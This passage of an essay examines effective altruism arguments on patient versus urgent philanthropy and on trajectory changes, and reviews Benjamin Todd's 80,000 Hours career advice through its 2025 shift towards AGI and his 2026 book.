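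The first starts from base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a person picked at random is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten for ourselves, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if we are among them as if we are not. MacAskill says the equivalent ratio for a positive result in a typical randomised trial is about three, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI or pathogens can provide evidence millions of times stronger. He thinks it more likely that we have made a mistake, especially since people more easily see the importance of events around them.

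His second argument is historical. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing of most existential risks and thought that women and people of other races mattered less. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, we should pass ours on too.

The base-rate argument seems weaker to me than it looks from the numbers, because we aren't people picked at random from all of history. We know we live early, on a single planet and during unusually fast growth. MacAskill replies that these facts would make any time in the next few centuries about as influential as today. This matters because a donor who can pass money on needs to know whether now is a better time to give than 2150, and living early in history doesn't settle that. A specific danger in the next few decades would, so the case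 for urgency depends on the evidence about particular technologies. The argument from 1600 has the same limit, because later generations can't use their better knowledge if a catastrophe has already happened.

### How much to spend now

The other main argument for patience is that resources grow if they are invested. The economist Philip Trammell made this case in another episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes about $17 million in 200 years. This overstates the gain in influence, because the world will also be richer by then. MacAskill calculates that if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, a fund's share of the world economy grows sevenfold over the same period.

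Trammell's rule is that, at a typical time, a fund should each year spend a percentage of its money equal to the chance that the money will become useless to the cause that year, and invest the rest. That chance is the sum of the risks that humanity goes extinct, the trustees drift from the donor's values or someone seizes the money. If the risks total 1%, a $100 million fund spends $1 million this year. With returns of 5%, the fund grows by about 4% a year, so after a century it spends roughly fifty times as much each year.

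The rule assumes that each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good. Call the fund W, the return r and the yearly risk d. Money saved for later grows at rate r, but the chance that it is still useful shrinks at rate d. A dollar also does less good when more is being spent alongside it. The best plan makes a dollar equally valuable in every year, which means that spending has to grow at rate r − d. The fund can afford this exactly if it starts with:

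spending per year = d × W

The return cancels out. A higher return provides more money later, but each later dollar then does proportionately less good.

Todd used Trammell's model to compare patient and urgent longtermists. People who think the next hundred years are unusually influential should spend a couple of per cent of their resources a year, and patient longtermists perhaps one percentage point less. Only people who think the next decade is special should spend much more, something like 10%. These figures cover only direct work, because Todd counts movement building as investment. He concluded that the disagreement makes little difference unless the influential period is very close. It does make little difference to the share they save, but going from 2% to 1% still halves the direct work done this year. Later in the conversation he gave a wider gap, between half a per cent and 4%.

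A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, quotes that wider gap and disputes the assumption that patience obviously favours saving. Todd had partly accepted this in 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), writing that work on today's problems helps a movement to grow, so patient longtermists might want plenty of it too. The percentages also apply better to a whole community than to each donor in it. In the simplest version of the model in Trammell's later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), patient funders spend nothing early on and leave that to the impatient ones.

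*Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, another forum post, questions whether donors should be the ones to invest. If donors gave poor people $10 billion today and the recipients invested it at 7% a year, the recipients would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. This is a good objection to holding back money meant for the poor, but a weaker one to saving for a future crisis, since the recipients wouldn't be saving for that.

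Trammell estimated that the effective altruism movement was spending about 5% of its assets a year, which he thought was a little high. But he told Wiblin and colleagues there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended less saving.

Koehler and Todd also disagreed about what to do if you can't decide between patience and urgency. Todd first suggested patience because it keeps more options open. Koehler thought missing an urgent problem would be the bigger mistake, and Todd conceded that an existential catastrophe we could have prevented is "the ultimate loss of optionality". He then mentioned an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman about discount rates, which set how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging a benefit's value under the two rates gives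 an effective rate of about 1.7% for a benefit in 100 years and 1.1% for one in 500 years. The effective rate falls towards 1% because a distant benefit counts for almost nothing at 5%, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. Uncertainty about the rate therefore gives the far future more weight. But that supports preventing extinction now as well as saving, so it doesn't answer Koehler's objection.

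### Todd's priorities and the dispute over broad work

Todd found the existential risk view most convincing, followed by the patient view, and gave the other two only a little weight. He leaned towards urgency overall, but still wanted the community to pursue all four views, because each kind of work has diminishing returns and people learn how well it works by trying it. He was unsure whether the community was too patient or too urgent. Many members were young and still building career capital, and the community's largest funder was saving most of its money.

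He was more confident that longtermists were doing too little broad work. Few of them thought it should come first, but many would have given it about 10% of resources, and he believed it was getting much less than a couple of per cent. Koehler pointed out that people outside the movement already work on preventing wars and raising economic growth. Todd granted that great-power conflict was not especially neglected. This weakens his case, because 10% may be a sensible share for the world to spend on broad work but not for one small movement.

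In episode 71, Wiblin had raised a different doubt. Someone who wants to improve decision-making has to choose among the world's million organisations without knowing which will matter at the crucial moment, so most of the effort could go to ones that won't. Todd largely agreed, and ranked movement building and research into priorities above improving institutions in general. Wiblin made an exception for US-China relations, which will probably matter whatever the crucial events turn out to be. His objection therefore applies to broad work without an obvious target, and not to the best examples. Todd wanted more research to find others like them.

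### The later case for trajectory changes

The least popular of Todd's four types has since gained prominent defenders. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats the future's expected value as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

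Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to his own view. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain raises it to 10%, a gain of two points. Perfecting Flourishing instead raises it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

The result depends heavily on the low figure for Flourishing. If we should expect to achieve 90% of what is possible, making survival certain gains 18 points and perfecting Flourishing gains only 8. MacAskill argues for a low figure because he thinks a great future is a narrow target and people probably won't converge on it. A world free of today's obvious problems might still fall far short, for instance by continuing a moral catastrophe that its people don't recognise.

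It is also much less clear how to improve Flourishing. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he ranks the work only roughly on par with ensuring survival. His suggestions include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving AI good values as well as making it controllable, and improving how people decide on space governance and the rights of digital beings. He would aim for what he calls "viatopia" rather than a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is very low, many options remain open and society can work out where to go next.

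*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) sets out the two-factor model more formally and reaches the same conclusion about priorities. In 2020, Todd had ranked patience second based on arguments from these two researchers. Their newer work supports acting on trajectory changes now, because MacAskill thinks the choices of the coming decades may be unusually hard to reverse.

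## Where Todd thought the career advice might be wrong

### The advice and how people misread it

Someone who accepts these arguments about the future still has to choose a job. Todd gave Wiblin and colleagues a process for choosing that starts with the world's problems rather than the reader's strengths:

1. Decide which global problems are most pressing, and which of them to work on.
2. Find the bottlenecks that are holding back progress on the problem, and list careers that could help to remove them.
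3. Narrow the list by personal fit and career capital.
4. Identify your main uncertainties about the remaining options, and investigate them with cheap tests first.
5. Take the option that would do the most good if it went well, keep a backup, and review the choice about once a year.

The easiest way to test a job is usually to talk to somebody who does it. Todd had met an academic who had thought hard about taking a year's sabbatical somewhere else but had not considered visiting the place for a week.

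The fifth step is to favour what Todd calls the "upside option", even if a safer one looks better on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe career does 3 units of good a year. A risky one has a 10% chance of doing 20 a year and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 2. Over 40 years, the safe career produces 120 units, while trying the risky one for two years and switching if it fails produces about 183 on average. This only works if two years are enough to find out whether the risky career will succeed, and if the safe one is still available afterwards. Todd would first rule out anything that might do serious harm, and he wants people to have a "plan Z" they could live with if everything else failed.

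Many readers took away the simpler message that they should start in consulting or another prestigious corporate job to build career capital. Todd thought 80,000 Hours had overemphasised consulting. People who moved from consulting to nonprofits seemed to reach about the same level as those who had worked in nonprofits all along. Consulting also gives people little chance to test the careers they might want in the long run. He mentioned someone choosing between consulting and becoming a magician, with a realistic chance of a major television show in India. 80,000 Hours found the magic career more exciting because it would be a more impressive achievement and would teach the person how to build an audience in a very important country.

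No general list could include that option, and Todd complained that people treat his organisation's lists as rankings of the best careers for everyone, though he meant them as prompts. Wiblin had also seen people give too little weight to their choice of problem. They would say one problem was ten times as good to work on as another, then choose the other because a job came up there sooner.

### Specialist or transferable skills

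Todd's first doubt in September 2020 was whether to recommend specialist or transferable career capital. Specialist career capital, such as expertise in AI safety, is useful in few careers, while transferable career capital, such as management skill, is useful in many. He told Koehler and colleagues he was still unsure which was generally better, though the answer makes a big difference to the advice. If specialist capital is better, people should bet on a likely priority for the next couple of decades and train for it, but if transferable capital is better, they should get very good at something generally useful.

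Whether to specialise depends partly on how likely today's priorities are to last. A problem not yet recognised, which Todd calls "cause X", may prove more pressing and replace them. The choice also depends on how much better specialists do if the priorities last, how much worse they do if cause X replaces them, and how pressing cause X is.

As an illustration, suppose specialist skills are worth 10 if today's priority lasts and 2 if cause X replaces it, while transferable skills are worth 5 either way. If the chance that the priority lasts is p, specialising wins when

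10p + 2(1 − p) > 5

That requires p to be above 37.5%. If cause X is twice as pressing as the old priority, work on it counts double, so the specialist gets 4 and the generalist 10. Specialising is then better only if p is above about 55%.

These thresholds fall quickly if the specialist skills are useful elsewhere. If those skills are worth 4 after a switch rather than 2, the thresholds are about 17% and 29%. Todd made this point about the careers his organisation recommends, many of which have good backup options. A master's degree in machine learning, for example, is a specialist qualification for AI safety, but plenty of other employers want it.

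The calculation also assumes that the old priority stops being worth working on. If it is as pressing as ever, the specialist can stay and still achieve 10, as much as the generalist achieves on a cause X that is twice as pressing. Todd similarly said that being unable to switch hardly matters if cause X is only a little better. So the possibility of a new problem is a fairly weak reason to avoid specialising, much weaker than the possibility that today's priorities are mistaken.

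Todd leaned towards specialising eventually, because most of the highest-impact careers require it. Someone who needs both specialist and transferable skills should get the transferable ones first, while it is still easy to change plans. He also thought specialising looked better for the community, since 10,000 experts in different fields would be more useful than 10,000 McKinsey consultants. But individuals have good reason to be more cautious than the community would like, because each has only one career, while the community can spread its risk across many fields. Among transferable careers, Todd was most excited about the civil service and journalism, where people can move between problems without leaving their profession.

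### Personal fit

His second doubt was that readers remember a list of careers better than advice to consider their own circumstances, so they might choose a listed career in which they would be good but not outstanding. For example, 80,000 Hours slightly favoured economics over psychology because an economics doctorate is useful both in policy and in research on priorities. But someone who only just succeeds as an economist might have done original work as a psychologist.

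Todd multiplies the factors in a person's impact, so a better fit can outweigh a career's lower place on the list. If economics is worth one and a half times as much as psychology, a person who would be twice as productive in psychology should choose psychology. Differences in fit can be much larger than twofold in research, policy and entrepreneurship, where he thinks the best people achieve far more than the typical person.

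Koehler suggested that the emphasis might be fine as it was. People have heard since they were 11 that they should choose a career by what they are good at, so extra stress on what the world needs may correct the balance. Todd mostly agreed, but he worried about keen followers of 80,000 Hours, who had heard its side too often and were also the most likely to act on its advice. He later told Koehler and colleagues about a survey in which around 76% of the most engaged effective altruists were aiming to work at an effective altruism nonprofit. It is unlikely that one small group of employers was the best fit for three-quarters of them, though the survey doesn't prove that the lists caused this.

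Stressing fit more would help only if people can judge it, and Todd said no predictor of job performance is very reliable. He recommended asking people in the field what success takes and how you compare, then trying the work. He had also found it useful to mark which activities in the last two weeks of his calendar had given him energy. Koehler added an encouraging point from Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, that the less you know, the more you learn from a single conversation.

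### Replaceability and what the community needed

Fit also matters for replaceability, the question of what would have happened if someone else had taken the job. Effective altruists once argued for earning to give on the grounds that someone else will do similar work if you turn down a charity job, whereas whoever takes a banking job in your place will probably keep the money. In the November 2020 conversation, Todd agreed that this favoured earning to give but rejected the extreme version, in which a charity worker has no impact.

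He defined a replaceability factor as a person's true impact divided by their apparent impact. If a doctor seems to save 100 lives but only ten more people survive than would have done otherwise, the factor is 10%. He thought four things determine it:

- Diminishing returns: Britain's existing doctors already treat the most urgent cases, so an extra doctor does less good than the average one.
- Supply and demand: an extra person willing to be a doctor pushes pay down slightly, so hospitals hire a few more, but the total probably rises by less than one. It may not rise at all in a profession with fixed numbers. A growing start-up that hires everyone above a certain standard gains a whole extra person.
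- Impact that pay doesn't reflect: some surgeons and academics achieve much more than colleagues on the same salary, so a replacement would achieve less.
- Spillovers: the person you displace does something else, which may also be valuable.

Todd thought replaceability might cut a person's impact by about 50%, which he considered small next to the uncertainty about which organisation or problem to choose. This is reasonable for small nonprofits. Even the top few applicants often differ a lot, and if you are twice as good as the next one, your replacement would achieve half of what you do. The unsuccessful applicant may also go on to work on the same problem. In a large profession, replaceability may reduce impact much more. Todd guessed that supply and demand alone would halve a person's impact on average, and diminishing returns would reduce it further. He expected an extra doctor to achieve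 far less than the average one, so would-be doctors should take replaceability more seriously than his overall 50% figure suggests.

Koehler raised a problem with spillovers. If there are only a hundred good jobs and you take the last one, the person you displace has no other useful work to move to. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, though the displaced person could always earn to give.

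The objection mattered in 2020 because Todd believed effective altruism had become short of places for people to work. Around 2012, he said, the movement was short of money, and 80,000 Hours paid salaries of about £15,000. Then Open Philanthropy began to give much more, and the movement was short of capable people instead. By 2020 it had plenty of interested graduates but too few people with particular skills, and too few managers to train the rest. He contrasted this with Teach For America, which can take on large numbers of graduates and put them to work.

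His evidence included a hiring round at Open Philanthropy. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims, but it gave trials to about 12 and hired five. Because Open Philanthropy could afford to hire more people, Todd inferred that it was still short of those who could do excellent research straight away, though he acknowledged that a shortage of managers could also explain the result. Global health was different, because GiveWell's top charities could have used roughly another $100 million.

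Todd advised job seekers to apply widely. A typical application has a 1% to 10% chance of success, so people may need to make between ten and a hundred. Howie Lempel, a colleague, applied to about 30 places and almost all turned him down, but he got an offer from the Brookings Institution, one of the most prestigious think tanks. Todd also encouraged people to look beyond effective altruism organisations to government, universities and other nonprofits.

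### Whether the list of problems is right

Todd's third doubt was that 80,000 Hours might be recommending the wrong problems, most obviously because longtermism is new and could be mistaken. The usual alternative is "near-termism", whose supporters mostly work on global health or factory farming. Todd disliked the name because most near-termists agree that future generations matter. They prefer work that is good by common sense to more speculative projects, and Koehler added that they want feedback on whether their work succeeds.

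Todd wasn't sure he would join the near-termists if he gave up longtermism. He might become a "medium-termist" instead, and count costs and benefits over hundreds of years, as economists do, while discounting the later ones quite heavily. He could imagine that leading him to work on climate change, but also on preventing pandemics or on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So two of his main priorities, pandemics and AI, might still make sense without longtermism. The near-termists' worry about method is a stronger objection to them, because it is hard to tell whether work on either is succeeding.

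How much a wrong list matters depends on how much the problems differ. In episode 71, Todd described a survey of leaders in effective altruism, whose median answer was that a dollar given to a fund for the long-term future did about 20 times as much good as one given to a global health fund. Their answers varied by about a factor of ten in each direction, and he thought the group leaned towards longtermism. Few people fit global health well enough to make up the difference if the true figure is 20, but many do if it is two.

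### The turn to AI in 2025

80,000 Hours has since narrowed its list. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced that its new efforts would go into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work humans can. The organisation thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant and that few people were working on them. It kept its older material online but had come to believe that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career involved this transition. 80,000 Hours now advertises its podcast as a source of conversations about AI.

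One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the organisation had always been about comparing problems, and was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. That is true, and 80,000 Hours was already recommending some problems over others in 2020. But if it concentrates on one problem, being wrong about it will do more harm, and its staff may be slower to notice cause X. Other commenters wanted it to keep a broad careers service under the old name and put the AI work under a new one.

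The decision depends much more on when AGI might arrive than on longtermism. If AGI could arrive by 2030 and is as dangerous as the organisation thinks, it threatens people alive now, so a medium-termist would also want to work on it. Because the timing matters so much, a forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. The request is sensible because a commitment made now would be harder to explain away later.

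### The advice in 2026

Penguin published Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, in May 2026. 80,000 Hours describes it as a completely revised edition of its career guide, with a big new section on AI. Todd discussed the book with Qureshi that month.

Todd advises choosing skills by starting with what is valuable now and adjusting for what AI is likely to change. He thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't become a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and may take a long time to close. That student should look for office work that is harder to automate, such as work involving managing people, social skills or messy problems. For someone who was undecided between college and a trade, the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be. Todd doesn't expect any skill to be safe permanently. The Super Data Science Podcast's *How to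 Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* summarises his view as continually moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear.

He also argued that automating part of a job often raises pay and employment. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so he estimated that AI makes them 20% or 30% more productive, and hospitals may then want more of them. Their employment has risen, and he put their average pay in the United States at around $500,000. But the argument depends on demand for scans. If demand didn't grow, a 25% rise in productivity would let hospitals manage with a fifth fewer radiologists. Todd considers the long-term outlook for jobs uncertain.

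Todd now emphasises more how many kinds of people can help. Concentration of power is largely a social and political problem, while protection against pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed were short of staff for operations, communications and policy, and Todd thinks people can move into these roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. This range of roles should ease his old worry about fit, since someone who would be a mediocre AI researcher may be an excellent manager, but it doesn't help people who would do their best work on another problem.

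The shortage in operations is also relevant to his first doubt. In 2019 he moved operations down the list because readers had filled many of the jobs, but by 2026 it was a leading bottleneck again. If needs can change that much in seven years, training for one vacancy is risky, but a skill like management may keep its value through several changes.

Todd's advice on timing depends on career stage. He described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a graduate can do 1 unit of good a year now, or train for three years and then do 3 a year. Training is better if more than four and a half years remain in which the work can make a difference. A senior official already does 3 a year, and the same training would raise that only to 3.5, so more than 21 years would have to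 remain for training to be better. The graduate therefore has a much stronger reason to plan for a slower transition, though even the graduate should start work at once if AGI will arrive by 2029 and work done after that will make no difference.

This urgency rests on forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, which could make progress much faster. In February 2026 Todd was shocked to hear people with strong forecasting records give a 10% chance of this happening within the year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, and said that many researchers at the leading AI companies felt the same. They can see how much the tools already help them, but their employers also benefit when people expect rapid progress.

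80,000 Hours reports a later forecast by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, who argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automates AI research. This supports Clark's dates more than it supports the 10% chance for 2026. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he too has ties to the industry. Even Clark's forecast leaves a 40% chance that AI research won't be automated by the end of 2028, which is high enough for a new graduate to want skills that will still be useful in the 2030s.
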